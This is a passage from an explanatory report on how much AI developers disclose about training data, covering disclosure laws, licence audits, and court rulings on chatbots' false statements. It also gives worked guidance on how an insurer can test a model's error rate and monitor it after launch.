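Apart from the tests of lineage, all of these methods check whether a model trained on a given text. An investigator must already have the text, so the methods cannot reveal an unknown falsehood or show what a corpus lacks. They also cannot establish whether the corpus as a whole is accurate, balanced or free of harmful material. An investigator who learned that a model had trained on the imaginary hospital's page would not know whether the dose was still correct or how many other pages contradicted it.

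A known set of false articles is a partial exception. The audits of the Pravda network described earlier could not separate the effects of training data from those of web search. In principle, a researcher could test whether an open-weight model was trained on a large collection of the network's articles, using closely matched articles that the model had not seen for comparison. A positive result would show that the model was trained on the articles, but the researcher would still have to test whether they had changed its answers.

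## What developers disclose about training data

Tests on a model can only check for texts the investigator already has. To learn what else is in a secret corpus, outsiders depend on documents that developers publish or that courts and regulators obtain. Most of these documents list broad kinds of data, such as public web pages and licensed archives. Readers can rarely judge from them how accurate or complete the data is.

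### Datasheets and system cards

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet explaining why its creators made it, what it contains, and how they collected and processed it. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues soon proposed a similar document for models, called a model card. Large developers now publish longer versions called system cards, which deal mainly with a model's abilities and risks.

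System cards usually cover training data in a few lines. OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-5 lists public information from the internet, information from partners, and information from users, human trainers and researchers. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 describes "a proprietary mix" of public web pages, non-public data from third parties, contractors' work, data from users who had opted in, and data that Anthropic generated itself. Neither card gives the size of any of these sources. According to Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Anthropic still described the data for its newer Claude Fable 5 in a similar paragraph in summer 2026.

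### Missing and wrong licences

Even a developer who wants to describe its data fully may not have the information. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) audited 1,858 text datasets from 44 widely used collections and checked each dataset's licence, which sets out how others may use it. On GitHub and Hugging Face, two popular sites for sharing code and data, more than 70% of the licences were missing, and more than half of those given were wrong. On Hugging Face, 66% of the licences analysed belonged in a different category of permitted use from the one shown, and the site often showed a more permissive licence than the creator had intended.

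The auditors traced the datasets back to their creators and reduced the share of datasets without a licence from about 72% to 30%. Much of the licence information therefore existed, but the hosting sites did not show it. Mahari and colleagues describe how developers repeatedly repackage datasets and come to treat a collection as a single source.

The audit covered fine-tuning datasets, so its figures do not apply to the web crawls used in pre-training. But a licence is one of the simplest facts to record about a dataset, so records of who wrote each text and when are probably no better than licence records.

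### Scores for transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 indicators, 20 of which concern data. These include the five largest sources of each kind, the mix of languages, and whether a third party has direct access to the data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), published in December, scored 13 companies. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, though part of the fall reflects stricter indicators and newly added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14.

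Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, and that they tended to score poorly on both how they acquired data and what it contained. Some companies that release their models' weights still scored poorly overall, including DeepSeek (32) and Alibaba (26). The four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing what went into their models, including data and computing power, perhaps because business customers are more likely to ask for this information.

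The index scores companies on how much they disclose, and none of its 20 data indicators measures whether the data is accurate. A company that described a corpus of unchecked forum posts in detail could therefore outscore one that kept a carefully checked corpus secret.

### The EU's public summary

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form and the deadlines:

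- For models that entered the EU market on or after 2 August 2025, the summary is due by the day of release.
- For older models, it is due by 2 August 2027.
- The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The summary must cover every stage of training but not the documents a model retrieves when it answers. A company that modifies someone else's model enough to count as its provider has to describe only the data it added.

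OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model's release in the EU. The table compares some of the summary's entries with the template.

| Subject | What the template requires | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three size ranges | More than 10 trillion tokens, the top range |
| Large public datasets | The name of each, with a link | Common Crawl |
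| Websites crawled by the developer | The top 10% of domain names, by amount of content | Kinds of site, such as patent repositories and document-sharing services |
| Private data from third parties | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Data from "a diverse set of domains and contexts" |
| User data | Whether the developer used it, and from which products | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex |
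| Machine-written data | Names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, as well as unnamed internal and third-party models |
| Illegal content | A general description of how the developer removes it | Measures that may include keyword rules, classifiers and matching against known files |

OpenAI's entry on websites seems to fall short of the template, which gives "example.com" as the format for the list. In its defense, OpenAI could cite the Commission's notice, which also describes the list as a summary in narrative form. If the entry gave domain names, readers could check whether a known propaganda site was among the larger sources. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they have used content from a particular domain, but this is voluntary.

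Large developers were slow to publish summaries of their training content. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. By summer, Maynard had found summaries for eleven models from seven developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, but still none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. Maynard attributes the gaps mainly to the later deadline for older models, but that does not seem to explain the missing summary for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. Without a central register, it is hard to be sure that a summary does not exist.

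The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it does not check whether particular works were in the training data. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

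### What a reader can judge from a summary

A well-completed summary may still reveal little about data quality. Blankvoort and colleagues graded the five documents they had found on transparency, meaning how clearly and fully each covered the template, and on usefulness to people affected by the training. The summary for Apertus, the Swiss model with public training data, scored best, at 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. A document for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored worst, at 33% and 25%, though Microsoft had not labelled it as the required summary. It lacked whole sections, and Microsoft answered a question about the data by saying that it follows the law.

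These grades apply to the documents, not the data. The summary for Bria 3.2, an image generator trained on licensed images, received full marks on data sources, partly because the template requires little information about licensed data.

The template has no field about accuracy. The GPT-6 Astra summary lists Common Crawl as a source of training data, but not what share came from there or how much survived filtering. It also states that OpenAI trained the model partly on the output of three earlier models, whose errors could have carried over.

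Coverage is also hard to judge, although the Commission hoped that summaries would help companies assess the diversity of a model's data. OpenAI describes "substantial representation across EU official languages" without giving figures, so someone who needs a model for Maltese could not tell whether it was trained on enough text in that language. The template does not require developers to disclose the proportions of different sources, because the Commission wanted to protect trade secrets.

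The summary is even less informative about harmful material. OpenAI lists methods it may use to remove illegal content, but does not say how much it removed or how often the methods fail. The template does not cover material that is harmful but legal, such as most bad medical advice. But with Apertus, a reader who finds the summary too vague can search the training data itself.

Maynard also points out that nobody audits the answers. Most are yes or no regardless of quantity, so a company that licensed one small archive gives the same answer as one that licensed nearly everything.

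### California's AB 2013

California has required a similar disclosure since 1 January 2026, under a law known as AB 2013. It covers generative AI systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022, with a few exceptions such as systems for national defence. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, describes the 12 required subjects. Developers must describe:

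- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serves the system's purpose
- the kinds of data and the approximate number of data points
- whether the data includes copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether and why the developer cleaned or processed it
- when the developer collected the data and first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

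OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in five short paragraphs. It gives the amount of data as "trillions of tokens" and describes the processing as "a variety of techniques". It refers readers to OpenAI's system cards for more detail, but the GPT-5 card describes the data in almost the same words.

The company's two disclosures also give different dates. According to the California document, OpenAI started collecting data in about 2018. According to the EU summary, the crawled data for GPT-6 Astra dates from about March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded. The earlier date may refer to the age of the material or to crawls by someone else, but neither document explains it.

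Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) goes through the legal requirements one by one, but its entry on sources does not name a dataset either. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to copy the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic. AB 2013 sets no penalty, so California would probably have to enforce it through its unfair competition law.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued California in December 2025. It argues that the law forces it to speak, is too vague, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. California replies that the law requires only high-level facts about a product, which help people compare systems and see where biases might come from. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. A federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later. Developers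 must still comply in the meantime.

### Why developers keep their data secret

Competition is the reason xAI stresses most. In its lawsuit, xAI describes training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company also argues that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. This is plausible, since Yandex's experiments showed how much a better choice of pages can improve a model. But a general description reveals much less than the full selection of pages, the filters and the proportions. The judge who refused to block the law criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

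CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by an AI policy group that supports the law, objects to xAI treating other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secrets. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes a brief the institute filed in the case, argues that people need to know how AI systems work to make informed decisions about using them.

Copyright lawsuits are another reason for secrecy. Mahari and colleagues think increased copyright scrutiny has discouraged developers from naming their sources. Wu (2025) reports in *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* that an OpenAI representative urged California lawmakers not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data. The representative pointed instead to the company's agreements with news organisations. Those agreements do not help an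 author who has no contract and wants to know whether a model was trained on their book.

Developers also cite safety. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave both competition and safety as reasons for not describing how the company built its training dataset. A detailed list of sources could show an attacker where to plant text. But attackers already know that developers crawl the open web, and a list would let outsiders look for planted pages. Details of how developers filter the data are probably more useful to an attacker than the names of large sources.

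### What courts and outside assessors can examine

Courts can order a company to hand over information that it would not publish, including details that a phrase such as "publicly available data" leaves out. In a case brought by authors, Judge William Alsup found in June 2025 that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and had bought and scanned millions of printed books. Wan and colleagues note that the company settled the case for $1.5 billion. In another case, court filings revealed that Meta had used books from the pirate library LibGen to train its Llama models.

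A lawsuit can also give outsiders access to the data itself. Lawyers for *The New York Times* and other newspapers told a court in November 2024 that they had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data for their articles. But such searches concern the works in dispute, and courts often keep the results confidential. The searches also establish where the data came from rather than whether it is accurate, and a text's accuracy does not depend on whether the developer bought or pirated it.

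Outside assessors now work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organisations, each with an agreed scope.

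Neither arrangement necessarily includes access to the training data. An assessor at OpenAI could examine the data only if the agreed scope allowed it. At Anthropic, an assessor with access like an employee's might still be unable to see the data, because the company restricts what employees can see.

### The dispute over a CRISPR-like discovery

A dispute in autumn 2026 showed how hard it is to check what a developer says about its data. Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery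 is sparking controversy* (October 2026), Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested.

Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, *The New York Times* reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026). Outsiders can compare the statement about training with the company's documents, but these do not establish whether it is true. The system card for Claude Opus 4 lists data from users who had opted in, but the statement may concern a newer model or users who had not opted in.

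In the EU's summary template, developers state whether they trained on user data and which products the data came from, but not which users' conversations it included. Their answers can also depend on how they read the questions. OpenAI answered "no" when asked whether it trained GPT-6 Astra on interactions with the model itself, presumably because nobody had used it before its release, but "yes" when asked about data from its other products, including ChatGPT.

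The Copenhagen team could also test whether Claude reproduces a long, distinctive passage that the team shared only with Claude. A match would be strong evidence that Anthropic had trained on the conversation, but the lack of a match would be only weak evidence that it hadn't. A few conversations would probably be too little text for a statistical test.

Someone with access to the full training data could search it for the team's DNA sequences and phrases, and report the result without publishing the data. That result would be much better evidence about training than any test an outsider could run. To check whether the biology team had seen the conversations, an assessor would need Anthropic's records of who had opened them.

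## What an organisation can do before and after adopting a model

An organisation that uses a model usually faces the consequences of the model's false statements, even if they stem from training data the organisation has never seen. Court records provide the best count of such cases. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented, typically citations of cases that do not exist. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), but judges have also sanctioned lawyers.

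The numbers fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter by late November and largely credits better models and tools for the decline. This fits the repeated tests described earlier, in which the newest models rarely invented references. But Hicks warns that AI can also produce arguments that subtly hurt the client, and checking that each cited case exists will not catch them.

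In October 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of the $290,000 the government paid for a report on the welfare system. According to Paoli (2025), the report cited academic papers that do not exist and a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. Fortune (2025) reports that Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a generative AI system, and said the corrections did not affect the report's findings.

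### Who is liable for a false answer

Two German courts ruled in May 2026 that companies were responsible for false statements their AI systems had made to the public. The Hamm case is closer to an ordinary user's position, because the defendant was a cosmetic treatment company with a chatbot on its website. A visitor asked whether the company's two managing directors, known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes, although neither has that qualification.

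The company argued that nobody could tell whether the wording of the question, faulty training data or missing safeguards had caused the error. It also said that its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's own texts, which contained no false claims about the two men. The court rejected these arguments in a judgment that the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published. It held that the chatbot's answers counted as the company's own conduct, whatever data they were based on.

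The court added that the company could reasonably have prevented the error before launch. Customers of such a business would obviously ask about qualifications, and the company had later fixed the problem easily with an extra instruction to the chatbot and a filter for the German word for "specialist". The company had switched the chatbot off as soon as it received the complaint, but refused to sign a binding promise or pay €260 in costs. It now faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each further breach. The court allowed an appeal and left open whether a company would also be liable if a user provoked the false answer with a leading question.

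In the other case, Google's AI Overview, a summary above the search results, had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. The court held in LG München I (2026) that the summary was Google's own statement and not just a list of search results. The summary cited a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers. Google argued that users could check the links, but the court held that this did not remove Google's liability. Connor (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that Google said it would appeal.

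A few days later, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a trademark case where the summaries stayed close to the search results. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) argues that the two rulings are compatible, because a company's risk grows as its AI's answers go further beyond their sources.

The law is less settled in the United States. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar American decision, but describes a California law that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. Defendants may still present evidence about whether the harm was foreseeable, so a record of careful testing could matter in court.

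### What an organisation can inspect

The options depend on the organisation's access to the model and its data. The estimates of effort in the table are rough.

| Access | What the organisation can inspect | Effort | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model through an API | Answers, the developer's public documents and sometimes token probabilities | Days, mainly to write and mark test questions | Nearly everything about the corpus, and often when the developer changes the model |
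| Open-weight model | Also the probability of any text, on a copy that does not change | Days for testing answers, weeks and a specialist for testing whether it trained on a text | What the corpus contains apart from texts the organisation already has |
| Fully open model | Also the corpus itself | Seconds to search for a phrase if an index exists, weeks to investigate a subject | Which documents caused an answer, unless someone retrains the model |
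| The organisation's own fine-tuning or retrieval data | Every document, with its author and date | Hours to weeks, depending on the number of documents | What the underlying model learned before, and how it will combine that with the documents |

Most organisations use a closed model with some documents of their own. They can learn most from testing the model's answers and checking those documents, so they should spend most of their time on these two tasks.

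### Deciding which errors matter

An organisation should first write down which false or harmful answers would do serious damage. A health insurer, for example, might want a closed model to answer its members' questions. A member wrongly told that an operation is covered could face a large bill, and one wrongly told that a symptom can wait may become seriously ill. Giving the wrong year for the company's founding would be embarrassing but harmless.

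The list determines what to test and which questions the model should not answer. It should also include questions that members are likely to ask, even if the insurer would rather they didn't. The cosmetic treatment company apparently had not considered one of the most obvious questions about its own doctors.

### Questions for the supplier

The insurer can then read the model's system card and, where one exists, its EU training summary. These documents rarely describe accuracy, but they may give a cutoff date or mention languages the model handles poorly. An hour or two is usually enough to read them. The supplier may be able to answer more specific questions.

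| Subject | Question | How the insurer can use the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Which medical references and insurance rules did the training data include? | Supply any important source that is missing |
| Dates | When did collection end for each main source? | Test rules and guidelines that have changed since |
| Filtering | What did the filters remove, and did anyone check for the loss of useful pages? | Test subjects that filters may remove, such as sexual health |
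| Machine-written text | How much of the medical text did a model write, and who checked the facts? | Test for errors that the earlier model is known to make |
| Known gaps | On which subjects and in which languages did the model do badly in your tests? | Add test questions or keep those subjects out of the service |
| Incident history | Which serious errors have customers reported, and what did you change? | Turn each error into a test question |

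A supplier that resells another company's model may not know the answers. It should say so, and the insurer should record the gap instead of accepting a general assurance that the data is of "high quality". Even a refusal is useful if another supplier answers, because the insurer can then compare the two.

The insurer can compare the incident history with public records. The OECD's incident monitor includes the Hamm case, under the title *German Court Holds Doctors Liable for AI Chatbot's False Medical Claims* (2026). The AI Incident Database lists incidents by company and distinguishes a system's developer from the organisation that deployed it. Both rely on public reports, so a supplier with no entries may simply have received less attention.

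### Contract terms

A contract can turn some of the supplier's answers into obligations. The most useful terms for the insurer would be:

- notice before the supplier changes or withdraws the model, with time to repeat the tests
- the option to stay on a fixed version for a stated period
- prompt warning of serious errors that other customers have found
- permission to test the model and share the results with regulators and outside experts
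- access to the records needed to investigate a complaint
- a limit on the supplier's use of members' questions for training
- a share of the cost if the supplier's written answers about the data turn out to be false.

A supplier is unlikely to guarantee that a model will make no false statements, and the insurer should be suspicious of any supplier that does. Suppliers more often promise to cover copyright claims, but that does not help a member who received wrong advice.

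A contract also does not determine who is responsible to the public. In the Hamm case, the court held the company responsible even though a contractor had built the chatbot. With good terms, the insurer might recover some of its losses from the supplier. A small customer will probably have to accept standard terms, but it can still compare those terms when choosing a supplier.

### Testing 500 questions

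The insurer draws 500 questions at random from last year's enquiries, removes personal details, and has two experienced employees mark the model's answers against its own rules and current medical guidelines. They find 10 wrong answers, or 2%. Another 500 questions would probably give a slightly different number. A common formula for the range of error rates compatible with such a result, the Wilson interval, is

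(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate (0.02), *n* is the number of questions (500), and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is 1.1% to 3.6%. If members ask 100,000 questions a year, the insurer should expect about 1,100 to 3,600 wrong answers.

The average also doesn't show large differences between subjects. Models are less reliable on facts that appear in few documents, so questions about rare conditions are likely to have a higher error rate. Suppose only 25 of the 500 questions are about rare conditions, but they account for 4 of the 10 errors. The insurer then tests another 300 questions on rare conditions and finds 48 errors.

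| Questions | Wrong | Error rate, % | 95% interval, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.1–3.6 |
| 475 on common subjects | 6 | 1.3 | 0.6–2.7 |
| 25 on rare conditions | 4 | 16.0 | 6.4–34.7 |
| Separate sample of 300 on rare conditions | 48 | 16.0 | 12.3–20.6 |

With 25 questions, the insurer cannot tell whether the model is wrong once in 16 times or once in three. Even if all 25 answers had been right, the true error rate could have been as high as 11%. The larger sample gives a usable estimate. The insurer should not simply add the 300 questions to the original 500, because rare conditions would then make up a far larger share of the test than of members' real questions.

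So far the model has had to answer every question. The insurer now repeats the 300 questions, instructs the model to answer "I don't know" when unsure, and passes the questions it declines to an employee. Suppose the model declines 60 questions, 36 of which it had previously answered wrongly and 24 correctly, and its other answers stay the same.

| Result on 300 rare-condition questions | Must answer | May decline |
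|---|---|---|
| Right | 252 | 228 |
| Wrong | 48 | 12 |
| Declined | 0 | 60 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 16% | 4% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 16% | 5% |

Accuracy falls from 84% to 76%, so a supplier who reported only accuracy would make the safer setting look worse. If a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points and a declined question scores nothing, declining gives the better total when

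228 − 12*c* > 252 − 48*c*, or *c* > 2/3

A wrong answer about a serious illness surely does more harm than that. The insurer needs enough staff to answer the questions the model declines. It also has to use the same instruction in the real service, since the results may not hold for a different one.

The employees who mark the answers will make mistakes as well. If they notice only four in five errors, the first 500 answers probably contain 12 or 13 errors rather than the 10 they found. If both employees mark every answer separately and discuss the cases where they disagree, fewer mistakes should remain.

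### Controlling the organisation's own documents

The insurer has complete control over the documents it gives the model to read. Each should have a named owner, a date and a next review date. When the rules change, the insurer should remove the old version as well as add the new one, because a search may return either. It should also limit who can edit the documents and keep a record of changes, since a careless or malicious edit can affect every answer on a subject.

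Correct documents do not guarantee correct answers. The cosmetic company's chatbot was wrong about the managing directors even though the texts behind it were correct. It may have confused them with other doctors there whom the company's website had at some point advertised as specialists, though the court did not establish this. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve documents still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Models have improved since, but the insurer should still check whether the document cited in an answer supports that answer.

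For the few questions where an error would be most serious, the insurer can write fixed answers or send the member to an employee. This is safer than relying on retrieval, and safer than fine-tuning the model on new rules, which can make it forget older facts.

### Monitoring and reporting

After launch, the insurer should store each answer with the question, the model version and the documents retrieved, for as long as privacy rules allow. Employees can then grade a random sample of answers every month, along with a separate sample of answers about rare conditions. The insurer should repeat its original test whenever the model, instructions or documents change.

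Repeating the same questions makes a change easier to detect. Suppose errors rise from 10 to 20 out of 500 after an update. With two unrelated sets of questions, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. With the same questions, the insurer can look only at the answers that changed, which would be 10 if the old errors remain and 10 new ones appear. If the update had made no overall difference to accuracy, all 10 changes would go in the same direction only about 0.2% of the time (2 × 0.5<sup>10</sup>). The insurer should keep some questions aside for these checks and not adjust its instructions to fit them.

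Members and other people affected by an answer also need an easy way to complain. When the Munich publishers emailed Google on 2 February 2026, Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. Eight days later, a search still produced a largely similar summary. The texts eventually changed, but according to SKW Schwarz, the court still saw a risk of repetition because the system could generate similar claims again.

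When the insurer confirms a serious error, it should stop the model from giving that type of answer, send a correction to the members who received it, and report the problem to the supplier. Depending on the harm, it may also have to inform a regulator. A public incident report would help other organisations that use the same model.

### How official guidance compares

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its generative AI profile, a voluntary guide to managing risks, in July 2024. The profile calls hallucination "confabulation" and lists it as one of 12 risks. NIST recommends checking suppliers before a purchase, writing quality and provenance requirements into contracts, verifying the sources in a model's answers, and planning for incidents. It also warns against judging a system from anecdotes or narrow tests.

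The profile has more than 200 suggested actions, so an organisation has to choose among them. It does not specify how many wrong answers are acceptable or how many questions to test, because both depend on the use. The insurer therefore needs its own list of harmful errors and its own calculation before it can apply the advice.

In May 2025, the US agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI, with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published *AI Data Security*. It covers risks from suppliers' data, deliberate poisoning, and drift, in which the data a system receives gradually becomes different from its training data. The agencies recommend tracking where data came from, restricting access, and using cryptographic hashes and signatures to detect unauthorised changes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code.

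These measures suit the insurer's own documents very well, but someone still has to check the contents, because a hash cannot detect errors that were there from the start.

The agencies also advise organisations to consider requiring model suppliers to certify formally that their systems are free from known compromised data. A large buyer may be able to get such a certificate, but it would cover only problems the supplier had discovered. It would not show that the remaining data was accurate or that the model had learned it correctly.

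### Whether testing makes data investigation unnecessary

There is a good deal of truth in the objection that the insurer should test the model's answers and ignore its training data, because members see only the answers. Data documents do not give error rates, and a model can fail to learn a fact that appears in its corpus. Post-training, instructions and retrieved documents also change the answers. If the insurer had to choose between a detailed description of the corpus and a good test using its own questions, it should choose the test.

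But a test covers only the questions someone thought to ask. If a failure affects one question in 10,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in 500 random questions is 1 − 0.9999<sup>500</sup>, or about 5%, yet the insurer should expect about 10 cases in a year with 100,000 questions. Planted behaviour can be even harder to find, because a test is unlikely to include the trigger phrase. The medical models trained on false articles, described earlier, also passed standard exams.

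The insurer can use information about the training data to decide what to test. If the supplier says that it stopped collecting medical guidelines in early 2025, the insurer can write questions about guidelines that changed later. If the corpus contained little text in a language that many members speak, the insurer needs a separate sample of questions in that language. This information also helps the insurer choose a fix after an error. Giving the model more documents may help if it lacked a fact, but probably won't if it had the fact and abandoned it when a member objected.

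The insurer itself cannot investigate a closed model's training data, and for most uses it does not need to. If planted or hidden failures would be unacceptable, it can choose a fully open model and pay specialists to search the data, though they could still miss a trigger that nobody suspects. Keeping the model out of decisions that could cause serious harm is usually cheaper and more reliable.

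### What a small organisation can skip

A small organisation can leave out membership tests, influence estimates and any search of a pre-training corpus. It can also skip the long questionnaire and contract negotiations if the supplier offers only standard terms. It can instead look up the model's cutoff date and known weaknesses in the published documents.

A small organisation should still list the errors that could cause harm, test the model and control its own documents. Writing sixty well-chosen questions and marking the answers takes perhaps a day. If the model gets all of them right, the organisation can be 95% confident that the error rate on similar questions is below about 5%. That may be good enough for questions about opening hours and returns policies, but not for medical advice, which the organisation should leave to a qualified person.

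Formal monitoring is also unnecessary if a knowledgeable employee reads every answer before anyone uses it. The employee has to open each cited source and check that it supports the text, especially in a court filing or a report for a client. If a chatbot answers the public directly, even the smallest organisation needs a way to receive complaints and someone who can switch it off.
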